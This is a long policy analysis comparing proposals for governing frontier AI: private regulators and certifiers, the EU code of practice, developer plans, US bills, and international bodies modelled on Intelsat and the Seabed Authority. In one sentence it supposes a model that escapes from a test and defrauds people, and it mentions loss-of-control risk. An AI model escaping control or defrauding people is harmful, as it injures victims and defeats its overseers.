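The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a ceiling on serious incidents, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer must hire one of them, but can choose which and switch later. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors the developer and penalises violations. The government checks the results and can revoke a regulator's licence.

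Suppose the government wants fewer AI-assisted break-ins to hospital computer systems. One private regulator might make developers verify the identity of customers who ask for help with hacking tools. Another might use its own AI to search developers' logs for attacks in progress. If the second method works better, developers and officials will notice, and the first regulator will have to improve or lose clients.

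Judging private regulators by their results works for harms that happen often enough to count. Officials can compare the number of break-ins traced to each regulator's clients. There is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so for the gravest risks the government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which is the work it hoped to delegate.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

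Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the competing regulators but lets developers stay out. The reward for joining is protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits by people seeking damages for an injury or loss. The scheme has five steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the AI industry.
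2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. Developers can apply to it for certification, and it audits them once a year.
3. A certified developer gets a "safe harbor". If a customer misuses its model and harms someone, the victim cannot sue the developer in tort.
4. The developer loses this protection if the private body withdraws the certificate. It is also unprotected if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
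5. The commission reviews the private bodies and can revoke the licence of a negligent one. Every developer that body certified then loses its protection.

Nobody in this scheme can stop a release. A developer without a certificate can sell whatever it likes and take its chances in court.

Ball's case for the protection is that AI will become a basic service like the telephone, and people who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A model can do so many things that a court would struggle to say which misuses its developer should have foreseen, and juries with no technical training would end up writing the first safety standards. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it was most at fault. Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims.

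Despite this protection, a developer can still be sued if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, because no customer misused the model. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws also remain possible. Ball would accept a weaker version in which the protection ends when damage passes a threshold such as $500 million. An earlier outline in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, offered certified developers protection from all tort liability in a state.

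Ball would certify companies rather than individual models because developers update their models almost weekly. The audits could therefore cover models that a company only uses internally. But a certified company would get no protection for harm from its own use of an unreleased model, so it would have less reason to seek certification for the models that outsiders know least about.

Ball's scheme also depends on developers wanting its main incentive, the protection, enough to accept audits in return. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, both likely customers, published plans that reject such a bargain, at least in its broad form. Their public position is that they should not have this protection, though they may be more willing to accept it in private negotiations.

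### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to European developers and their American competitors whether or not they sign a code. It requires any company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

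The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write it, and they took comments from about a thousand participants, including developers. The code came out in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a developer sets its own risk thresholds, tests its models against them and reports the results to the AI Office. The developer must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for a model much like one already shown to be safe.

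A company that signs the code gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must show this by other means and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

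This bargain is more durable than Ball's because the legal duty stays in place whatever the company decides about the code. The code's weakness is that developers still set their own thresholds, as they did in Seoul. Rules that industry helps to write also tend to follow what industry already does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar pattern in American states, where the toughest AI bills failed and more modest ones that match companies' existing practice became law.

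### The plans of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

Over six weeks in the summer of 2026, each of the three leading American developers, or its chief executive, published a plan for regulating frontier AI.

OpenAI went first, publishing *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026. The proposal would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would periodically examine security, powerful models in internal use and progress towards AI that improves itself. Separately, each large developer would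 hire an independent auditor every year. In return, OpenAI asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and argues for more government power over them, with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the example to follow. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that failed to meet high standards. The testers could be a public agency or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei cites regulatory markets as the model for the private option.

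Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published with the essay. Within six months of the law taking effect, a developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, then publish a review. An agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The framework suggests requiring the agency to ask a court for these remedies as one possible safeguard. Passing the tests would not make the developer immune from lawsuits.

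In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The brokers fund FINRA, and industry would provide most of the new body's money. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, the same period as in the June executive order on early government access. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

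Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that the body should have a majority-independent board and ideally start work before the end of the year. The SEC would supervise it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026). The SEC knows how to oversee a private regulator like this one, but it has no particular expertise in the subjects the body would cover, such as biological weapons.

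All three plans call for outsiders to test frontier models before release and for the United States to lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that all three would also set up bodies able to limit access to dangerous systems. OpenAI's text does not support this, because it explicitly leaves the release decision to the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) identifies this as a difference between OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's, while Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a disagreement over how much power Washington should have.

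Anthropic took a softer position with Congress. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider how a ban might hurt the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. After criticism, an Anthropic executive said the company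 would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to any agency that approves models. He predicts that such a "DMV for AI", named after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would delay American models but not Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's deadline would prevent a long queue, but it would also let models through untested if the agency were short of staff. A Congress that dislikes regulation could cause such a shortage by cutting the agency's budget.

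### Three proposals in Congress

The proposals before Congress in December 2026 grew partly out of a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated in June. Under the draft, each large developer would have to hire one or more "independent verification organizations", licensed by CAISI, to keep checking whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The office argued that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

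The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the two representatives' bill, says it would let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model's release if a verifier found the model too dangerous. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally backed the new version.

Trahan's revised bill now has two stronger rivals. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three would put their new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. They differ in these ways:

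- FRONTIER relies on verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- MONITOR also relies on verification organisations, but a developer would need a licence from the government before releasing an advanced model.
- SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, against standards that the government sets.

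SAFE also goes furthest in other respects. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require the company to keep people in charge of its research. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also promises civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the measures would start after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

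There is precedent for putting assessors inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Government evaluators would see an unreleased model while its developer was still working on it, which is not possible with an annual audit. The company would not pay their salaries, although some evaluators might hope to work there later.

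The main schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What the company gains | If the company breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The government sets outcomes, and private regulators write rules to achieve them | The regulator that the developer has chosen | A private regulator, if its rules allow | A choice of regulator | The private regulator penalises it |
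| Ball | Each licensed private body | That body, once a year | Nobody | Protection from tort claims over customers' misuse | It loses the protection |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office, within the limits of the AI Act | The developer and outside evaluators | The European Commission, for the EU market | A recognised way to show that it complies with the Act | The Commission can fine it for breaking the Act |
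| Hassabis | A standards body funded mostly by industry | The standards body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Nobody at first; later the body, for the US market | Prestige, and later access to the US market | No set penalty at first; later it cannot deploy the model in the US |
| OpenAI | Congress and CAISI | CAISI and certified assessors | Only the developer | One national law instead of many state laws | Unspecified "enforceable consequences" |
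| Anthropic | Congress and an agency; the developer writes its own safety framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, possibly only through a court | No legal immunity | Fines that rise with its global revenue |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Clear federal rules | Civil penalties |

### Assessors who need the developers' business

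An assessor whom developers choose and pay has a reason to go easy on them. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who predicts that under Anthropic's draft bill auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but a developer might still not rehire an evaluator who wrote a harsh report.

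The small number of frontier developers makes assessors more dependent on each client. If six developers shared three assessors, each assessor would have two clients on average, and losing one would cost it half its income. An accountant with 500 clients can risk losing a few by reporting findings they dislike.

Even a regulator with the power to block a product can rely too much on the company that makes it. The FAA, which Amodei cites as an example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual pushed the plane's nose down.

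Supporters of licensing reply that the government can choose assessors carefully. Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI developers, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from it. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the most generous evaluator. It suggests that an agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common fund could pay the evaluators.

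There is good evidence that the last two measures can work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested them in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on soot and dust, when in fact 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

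AI evaluators would be harder to check. A second inspector can measure the soot from the same chimney, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon. The Washington Examiner piece argues that this is a reason to use private verifiers, because the science is new and someone has to develop it quickly. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, makes a similar case for competing verifiers in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. They are probably right that several teams would invent better tests than one. That is a reason to pay for research by several teams, but doing so does not require letting a developer choose which team judges its model.

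Ball's main answer to lenient assessors is to revoke their licences. When a private body loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection, so careful developers should avoid a body known for laxity. The threat works only if the government is willing to carry it out. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four firms audited most large American companies. When prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they settled with it in 2005, partly because they feared being left with only three. A commission with three AI assessors would be under the same pressure to keep a lax one in business.

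In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked Congress to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They also called for mandatory, independent audits and for US states to remain free to pass stronger laws. Under this arrangement, a lenient assessor would be less useful to a developer because it could not lower the standard. The assessor could still mislead the officials who apply the standard, as the FAA's experience with Boeing shows.

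The government therefore needs some people who can repeat an assessor's tests. There are so few frontier developers that a public agency could examine all of them itself if Congress gave it the money and let it pay competitive salaries. Private assessors would be most useful for helping such an agency, but they are a poor substitute for it, because an agency that can't do the tests can't tell which assessors do them well.

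### The example company

If Congress adopted Ball's scheme and the example company obtained a certificate, the certifier would audit the company each year, including its unreleased model. But a training run in Texas could start and finish between two audits, and the certifier could not stop it in any case.

At the Gulf site, a private certifier would have an advantage over American officials because it could get access through the company's contract with the owner of the servers. The Gulf state could still refuse entry to the certifier's staff. In the EU, the certificate might impress customers, but it would not release the company from its duties under the AI Act, and an American safe harbour would not bind a European court.

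If the hospitals that thieves attacked with the stolen model sued the company in the United States, the company would invoke its protection. It is unclear whether this would succeed, because Ball sometimes writes of misuse by "others" and sometimes of misuse by customers, and a thief is not a customer. The statute would have to settle the point. The protection would fail in any case if a court found the company grossly negligent about security.

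The injured country could argue more broadly that the United States failed to exercise due diligence by making safety audits optional while taking away some victims' right to sue. The United States could answer that it had licensed and audited the certifiers. That would be a better defence than having no scheme, but not as good as having a binding security standard.

The company could also lose its protection through no fault of its own. Ball's newsletter describes a hypothetical case in which a certifier privately agrees to overlook a developer's weak security, and attackers then steal the data of hundreds of millions of people. If the example company used the same certifier, it would lose its protection on the day the commission revoked the certifier's licence. Ball expects that an innocent developer could find another certifier, while the guilty one would struggle to. The innocent company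 would still be unprotected for at least a few weeks because of its rival's misconduct, and this risk is meant to make it choose its certifier carefully.

### Why another country would trust the certificate

All of these schemes get their authority from the EU or from one country's legislature. If an American assessor passes a model, the Chinese or Brazilian government has no particular reason to believe the result, because it did not choose the assessor and cannot revoke its licence. It may also suspect that American officials would rather not find a fault in an American product.

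Governments usually solve this problem with mutual recognition, an agreement to accept each other's certificates. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, states recognise each other's airworthiness certificates as long as the standards behind them meet an international minimum, so an airline does not need a new certificate for every country its planes visit. But recognition depends on regulators continuing to trust each other. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, and in 2020 and 2021 the EU's regulator insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft fly in Europe again.

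AI has no agreed minimum standards yet. OpenAI asks for common standards so that an audit done in one country can count in another, and suggests that the existing network of government AI safety institutes could develop shared methods. Ball argues that private assessors can work across borders more easily than officials, and could carry American practices abroad. That would spare developers from repeating the same audit in several countries. It would not help a government that distrusts the American commission that oversees the assessor, unless that government could also license and inspect the assessor.

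Hassabis's proposal would eventually require foreign models to pass the American tests before deployment in the United States. A Chinese developer would then have to submit an unreleased model to a body working with American national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Beijing would probably forbid this, just as Washington would probably forbid an American developer to submit a model to a Chinese body. Secrecy would be an obstacle even between allies, because the tests for biological and nuclear risks draw on classified information. A foreign government might learn that a model had passed but not be allowed to see what the assessors had asked it to do.

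## International bodies in which companies hold a legal place

A government would have more reason to trust an international body's verdict on a foreign company's AI model if it had a vote in that body. Most international organisations give votes only to states. A few have also given companies rights and duties of their own, and several proposals for AI borrow from these organisations.

### Intelsat's two agreements

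The US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, in 1962 to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares and the public held the other half. The President appointed three of its 15 directors.

In August 1964 governments set up the organisation that became known as Intelsat through two linked agreements. Only governments signed the first. Each government either signed the second itself or chose "a communications entity, public or private" to sign it, in the words of the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The Postmaster General, a government minister, signed for Britain. Japan chose a telephone company, and the United States chose Comsat.

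The second agreement made the signatories joint owners of the satellites and required them to cover the cost. Comsat's share was 61 per cent, and Britain's was the next largest, at 8.4 per cent. Comsat also managed the system for all the owners.

Votes matched shares, so Comsat could pass an ordinary decision alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote. Comsat could get the extra points from Britain and France, for example, which had 14.5 together. For some of these decisions, 8.5 extra points were enough if the members had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 together, so the Europeans could delay Comsat on these matters but could not stop it if those three agreed with it.

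Intelsat's permanent agreements took effect in 1973. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) gave each state one vote in an Assembly of Parties, which considered general policy. A Board of Governors ran the business. Votes on the Board depended on each signatory's investment, which depended on how much it used the satellites, and no governor could cast more than 40 per cent. According to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005), Comsat had 22 per cent of the traffic in 1999, so it put up 22 per cent of the capital and cast 22 per cent of the votes.

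The operating agreement among the signatories also gave Comsat access to international arbitration. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) made a tribunal's decision binding on any signatory that was a party to the dispute, even a private company. But national law still governed each signatory's relations with its own government. Under American law, the President could supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies, so Comsat was never fully independent in how it voted.

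Intelsat achieved its founders' aim, launching its first satellite in 1965 and covering every inhabited continent by 1969. Its leading member, the United States, changed its position in 1984, when President Reagan decided that the national interest required separate satellite systems to compete with Intelsat. According to Katkin, every other member supported a resolution urging countries not to take part in rival systems between the United States and Europe. American regulators licensed one anyway, and the company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. In 2000 Congress required Intelsat to privatise, which many of its managers had come to favour because they wanted more freedom to compete. Private investors bought the satellites for $5 billion in 2005.

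### A seabed contract and a sponsoring state

The International Seabed Authority deals with mining companies more directly. It regulates mining of the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A company that wants to explore there needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a state party. The contract gives the company an exclusive right to explore an area, usually for 15 years, and requires it to study the environment and report on its work. If the company and the Authority disagree about the contract, either can take the dispute to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

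The sponsoring state has to supervise the company. Nauru, a Pacific island country with about 12,000 people, sponsored a mining company and wanted to know what it might have to pay if something went wrong. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the chamber said that a sponsoring state must have suitable laws and enforce them, and that it also has duties of its own, such as taking precautions where the science is uncertain. The state is liable only if it fails in these duties and the failure causes damage. If it has met them, the company alone is liable, and the victims may get nothing if the company cannot pay. The chamber suggested a trust fund to cover such damage.

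The judges held rich and poor states to the same general standard because they feared that companies would otherwise look for "sponsoring States of convenience", much as shipowners register ships in countries with light rules.

Suppose the example company, sponsored by the United States, had a similar contract with an AI authority. The contract could set a security standard for every copy of the unreleased model, including the one at the Gulf site. If thieves took that copy because the company had ignored the standard, the company would have broken a duty it owed directly to the authority. The United States would also be liable if its poor supervision had contributed to the theft.

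However, an AI authority would have less to offer the company. Parties to the sea convention must not recognise a claim to seabed minerals unless the claimant obtained it through the Seabed Authority. The example company already has its chips and data centres, in states that let it use them. Governments would have to give an AI authority control over something the company needs, such as new chips or a shared training cluster.

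### The Metals Company's American route

The Metals Company, based in Canada, owns the company that Nauru sponsors and another that Tonga sponsors. For years it explored for nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt and other metals, while the Authority's members argued over rules for commercial mining. In April 2025, with the rules still unfinished, the group's American subsidiary applied to the US government for a licence instead.

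The United States could offer this route because it had never ratified the convention. Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep Sea Mining Permit Times* (2026) explains that the country has attended the Authority as an observer and has its own regime for American mining companies. The Trump administration wanted to use the relevant law, which dates from 1980, quickly, and in January 2026 it introduced a rule that combined two stages of licensing. The company then applied for about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 the year before, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance*. The company expects the process to finish by the end of March 2027.

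The company still has ties to the Authority. *The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone* reports that the company submitted almost a decade of exploration data to the Authority's database in 2026, while a second American application was moving forward. Greenpeace (2026) quotes the Authority's Council asking for recommendations on "the outcome of the inquiry" into whether contractors had kept to their contracts.

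Leaving may still be risky. Experts told S&P Global that companies with American licences could face expensive litigation. The Metals Company also relies on partners in countries that have joined the convention, including the Swiss engineering group Allseas, which owns its mining ship. Those countries cannot withdraw an American licence, but they could put pressure on the partners.

This case shows a risk for any AI agreement that some countries don't join. A developer could sign a contract with an international authority, benefit from its status as a contractor for years, and then move the work to a subsidiary in a country outside the agreement. Chip controls might stop a small country from hosting that work, but they would not stop the United States.

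### States that answer for private spacecraft

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 solves part of the problem by making each state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Private activities require the "authorization and continuing supervision" of the appropriate state. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which already had private satellites.

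Article VI is stricter than the ordinary law of attribution, because a government can be responsible for a private company's conduct even if the government gave no instructions. This gives governments a reason to pursue companies that launch from other countries. In 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, put four small satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after American regulators had refused permission. The regulators then fined the company $900,000.

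If an AI treaty copied Article VI, the United States would be responsible for the example company's breaches of the treaty as if they were its own. In the attack on the hospitals, the injured country would still have to connect the harm to something the company had done wrong, such as leaving the weights poorly protected, because the thieves' conduct would not count as the company's activity.

A second space treaty, the Liability Convention of 1972, would help the injured country more. It makes a launching state pay for damage its space object causes on the ground, without proof of fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million. An equivalent rule for AI would make a developer's home state pay for harm from a stolen model. Governments accepted this risk for a few launches a year, but they would probably be much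 less willing to accept it for models that millions of people use and thieves can copy.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has developed the satellite precedent furthest. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that a joint project with American allies is a realistic way to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people are paid for. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds a tentative design and a draft treaty.

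Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. The shares would be as follows:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them.
- The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries "in good standing", including non-members that do not train frontier models without permission.
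- Other countries, large companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Only countries could vote. A private developer such as the example company would build models under contract and could own non-voting shares that paid a profit. Its legal position would be weaker than Comsat's.

The project would own the models. If feasible, it would encrypt the weights and split them between the nine founding countries, six of which would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches. Members could not train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project without its approval.

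The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or choosing the developer, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The second condition may be essential to stop the United States from making these decisions alone too. If companies and individuals bought all of the 23 per cent, and the project did not count their shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds. The draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote, so in that case the United States could decide everything alone.

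Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore start one alone, as long as the run complied with a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes. The other founders could still use the kill switches.

China could join, buy shares and vote, but it would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes Washington would refuse to let it be one. Taiwan would not be a founder either, so that China would find it easier to accept membership. If China stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models, it would receive some of the profits and access to some of the project's products. If it kept training them, members would stop all AI-related trade with it.

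### Belfield's partnership and Bostrom's shareholders

Belfield proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models at high-security sites. The companies would be partners instead of contractors, so their contract with the governments would have to settle who owned the weights and who voted on what. The governments would start with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and then bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. Agreements with adversaries would come last, so China would be outside the partnership at first.

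One of Belfield's main arguments is that, if spending kept growing as it had, a frontier data centre in 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford. But the largest American technology companies have since raised very large sums on their own. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made more than $300 billion in capital investments in 2025. Governments would probably have to offer such companies something scarcer than money, such as electricity, building permits or early access to chips.

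In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which one or more private companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments everywhere could buy shares. Rival states could buy them too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Bostrom presents the model as close to the status quo and makes no strong claim that it is best.

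The company would own the weights. The host government, most likely the United States, could still ban an unsafe product or halt development until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Putting data centres in several countries would make that promise harder to break.

| | Forethought | Belfield | Bostrom |
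|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the weights? | The international project | The partners' contract would decide | The company |
| Who votes? | Countries, mostly in proportion to their shares | The United States leads, with allies and companies as partners | Shareholders, possibly with very unequal votes |
| Who can stop training? | The founders, with kill switches | National regulators, by refusing permission for a run | The company, or the government of the host country |
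| How is China treated? | It may join, but not as a founder | Agreements with adversaries come last | It may buy a limited share |

### A vote to pause the example company

Suppose four states share a large training cluster under Intelsat's voting rules. The United States names the example company as its signatory, while Germany, Japan and the Gulf state name public bodies. The company uses 60 per cent of the cluster, and the public bodies use 18, 12 and 10 per cent.

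Under the 1971 rules, the company can cast only 40 per cent of the votes. Its other 20 percentage points go equally to the three public bodies, about 6.7 each.

| Signatory | Share of use | Votes under the 1964 rules | Votes under the 1971 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example company, for the United States | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Germany's public body | 18% | 18 | 24.7 |
| Japan's public body | 12% | 12 | 18.7 |
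| The Gulf state's public body | 10% | 10 | 16.7 |

The 1964 rules would require 72.5 points for an important decision, 12.5 more than the company's 60. The company could reach this with Germany alone. With only Japan, it would fall half a point short, so without Germany it would need both Japan and the Gulf state.

Under the 1971 rules, an important decision requires two thirds of the votes. The company would now need two partners, because even with Germany it would have only 64.7 points. Intelsat also had rules on how many governors had to agree, but they assumed a board of about twenty.

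Suppose the other three want the company to pause a dangerous training run. Together they have 60 points, too few under the 1971 rules, so the company keeps training. The 40 per cent cap makes it harder for the company to get its way but does not remove its veto.

If every large run instead needed the board's approval in advance, the company would have to win over two of the other three members, and any two of them could stop the run by voting against it. Whether runs need advance approval matters more for safety than the exact number of votes each member has.

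The founders could also give the decision to an assembly like Intelsat's, where each state had one vote and a two-thirds majority could decide. Germany, Japan and the Gulf state could then pause the run over American objections. But Intelsat's Assembly had little power over daily business, and the United States would be unlikely to give an AI assembly the power to pause a run.

Tying votes to use suited Intelsat because the heaviest users paid for most of the satellites and had the most to lose from bad service. On the AI cluster, the same rule would give the most votes to the developer the others most need to restrain. If American law let the US government tell the company how to vote, the government would hold the veto, as it largely did with Comsat; otherwise, a private company could overrule three governments.

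### Most of the world outside the club

Forethought concedes that the small founding group it proposes would be unjust to most of the world's people, but doubts that a larger group could reach an agreement in time. The American negotiators also chose a small group in the 1960s. They avoided the UN, partly because they feared Soviet delays and partly because developing countries would have wanted one vote per state. They reached a deal two years after Congress passed the law on Comsat.

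Intelsat became more inclusive, growing from 85 members when its permanent agreements were ready to nearly 150 by the 1990s. The permanent terms limited the American vote and ended Comsat's management, as the Europeans had hoped when they accepted a weak position at the start. Forethought also proposes starting with temporary terms, but its deadline for permanent ones is five years after the project develops AGI or 2045, whichever comes first.

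That may be too late. A country that joined Intelsat in 1975 had missed some years of service, but from then on its telephone calls travelled over the same satellites as everyone else's. A country that joined an AGI project after its founders had built AGI might have very little left to decide. It would also have less bargaining power than before. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that outsiders can threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment from a single leading country, but not from a group that includes the whole supply chain.

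The 10 per cent of shares reserved for countries in good standing would help outsiders more with income than with influence. Half of these shares would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, would receive about 0.9 per cent of all shares. A seat on the board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so India would have to buy more. Small founders such as New Zealand, by contrast, would have a say in every major decision.

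Admitting more countries early would also increase the risk of theft, because each one would give spies another place to steal the weights from. One online reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that the difficulty of stopping the technology from spreading could by itself make a multilateral project undesirable. Countries outside the core could still have votes without holding any weights, which would reduce the risk considerably. If the founders refused to admit them even on those terms, their reason would be that they wanted to keep control.

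### Dividends and safety

Wide shareholding would probably spread the profits from AI better than it would spread control. Bostrom estimates that the world's stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where zero means that everyone has the same amount and one means that a single person has everything. A project owned by the US government would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because it would leave out nearly 96 per cent of the world's people.

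Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to their ownership. Bostrom illustrates this with class A shares that carry one vote each, class B shares that carry ten and class C shares that carry 1,000. If a company issued 900 class A shares, 90 class B and 10 class C, the class C holders would own 1 per cent of the company and cast about 85 per cent of the votes. A foreign government that bought 200 class A shares would get a fifth of the profits but less than 2 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders often keep control when they sell shares. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has controlled Meta for years with around 13 per cent of its stock.

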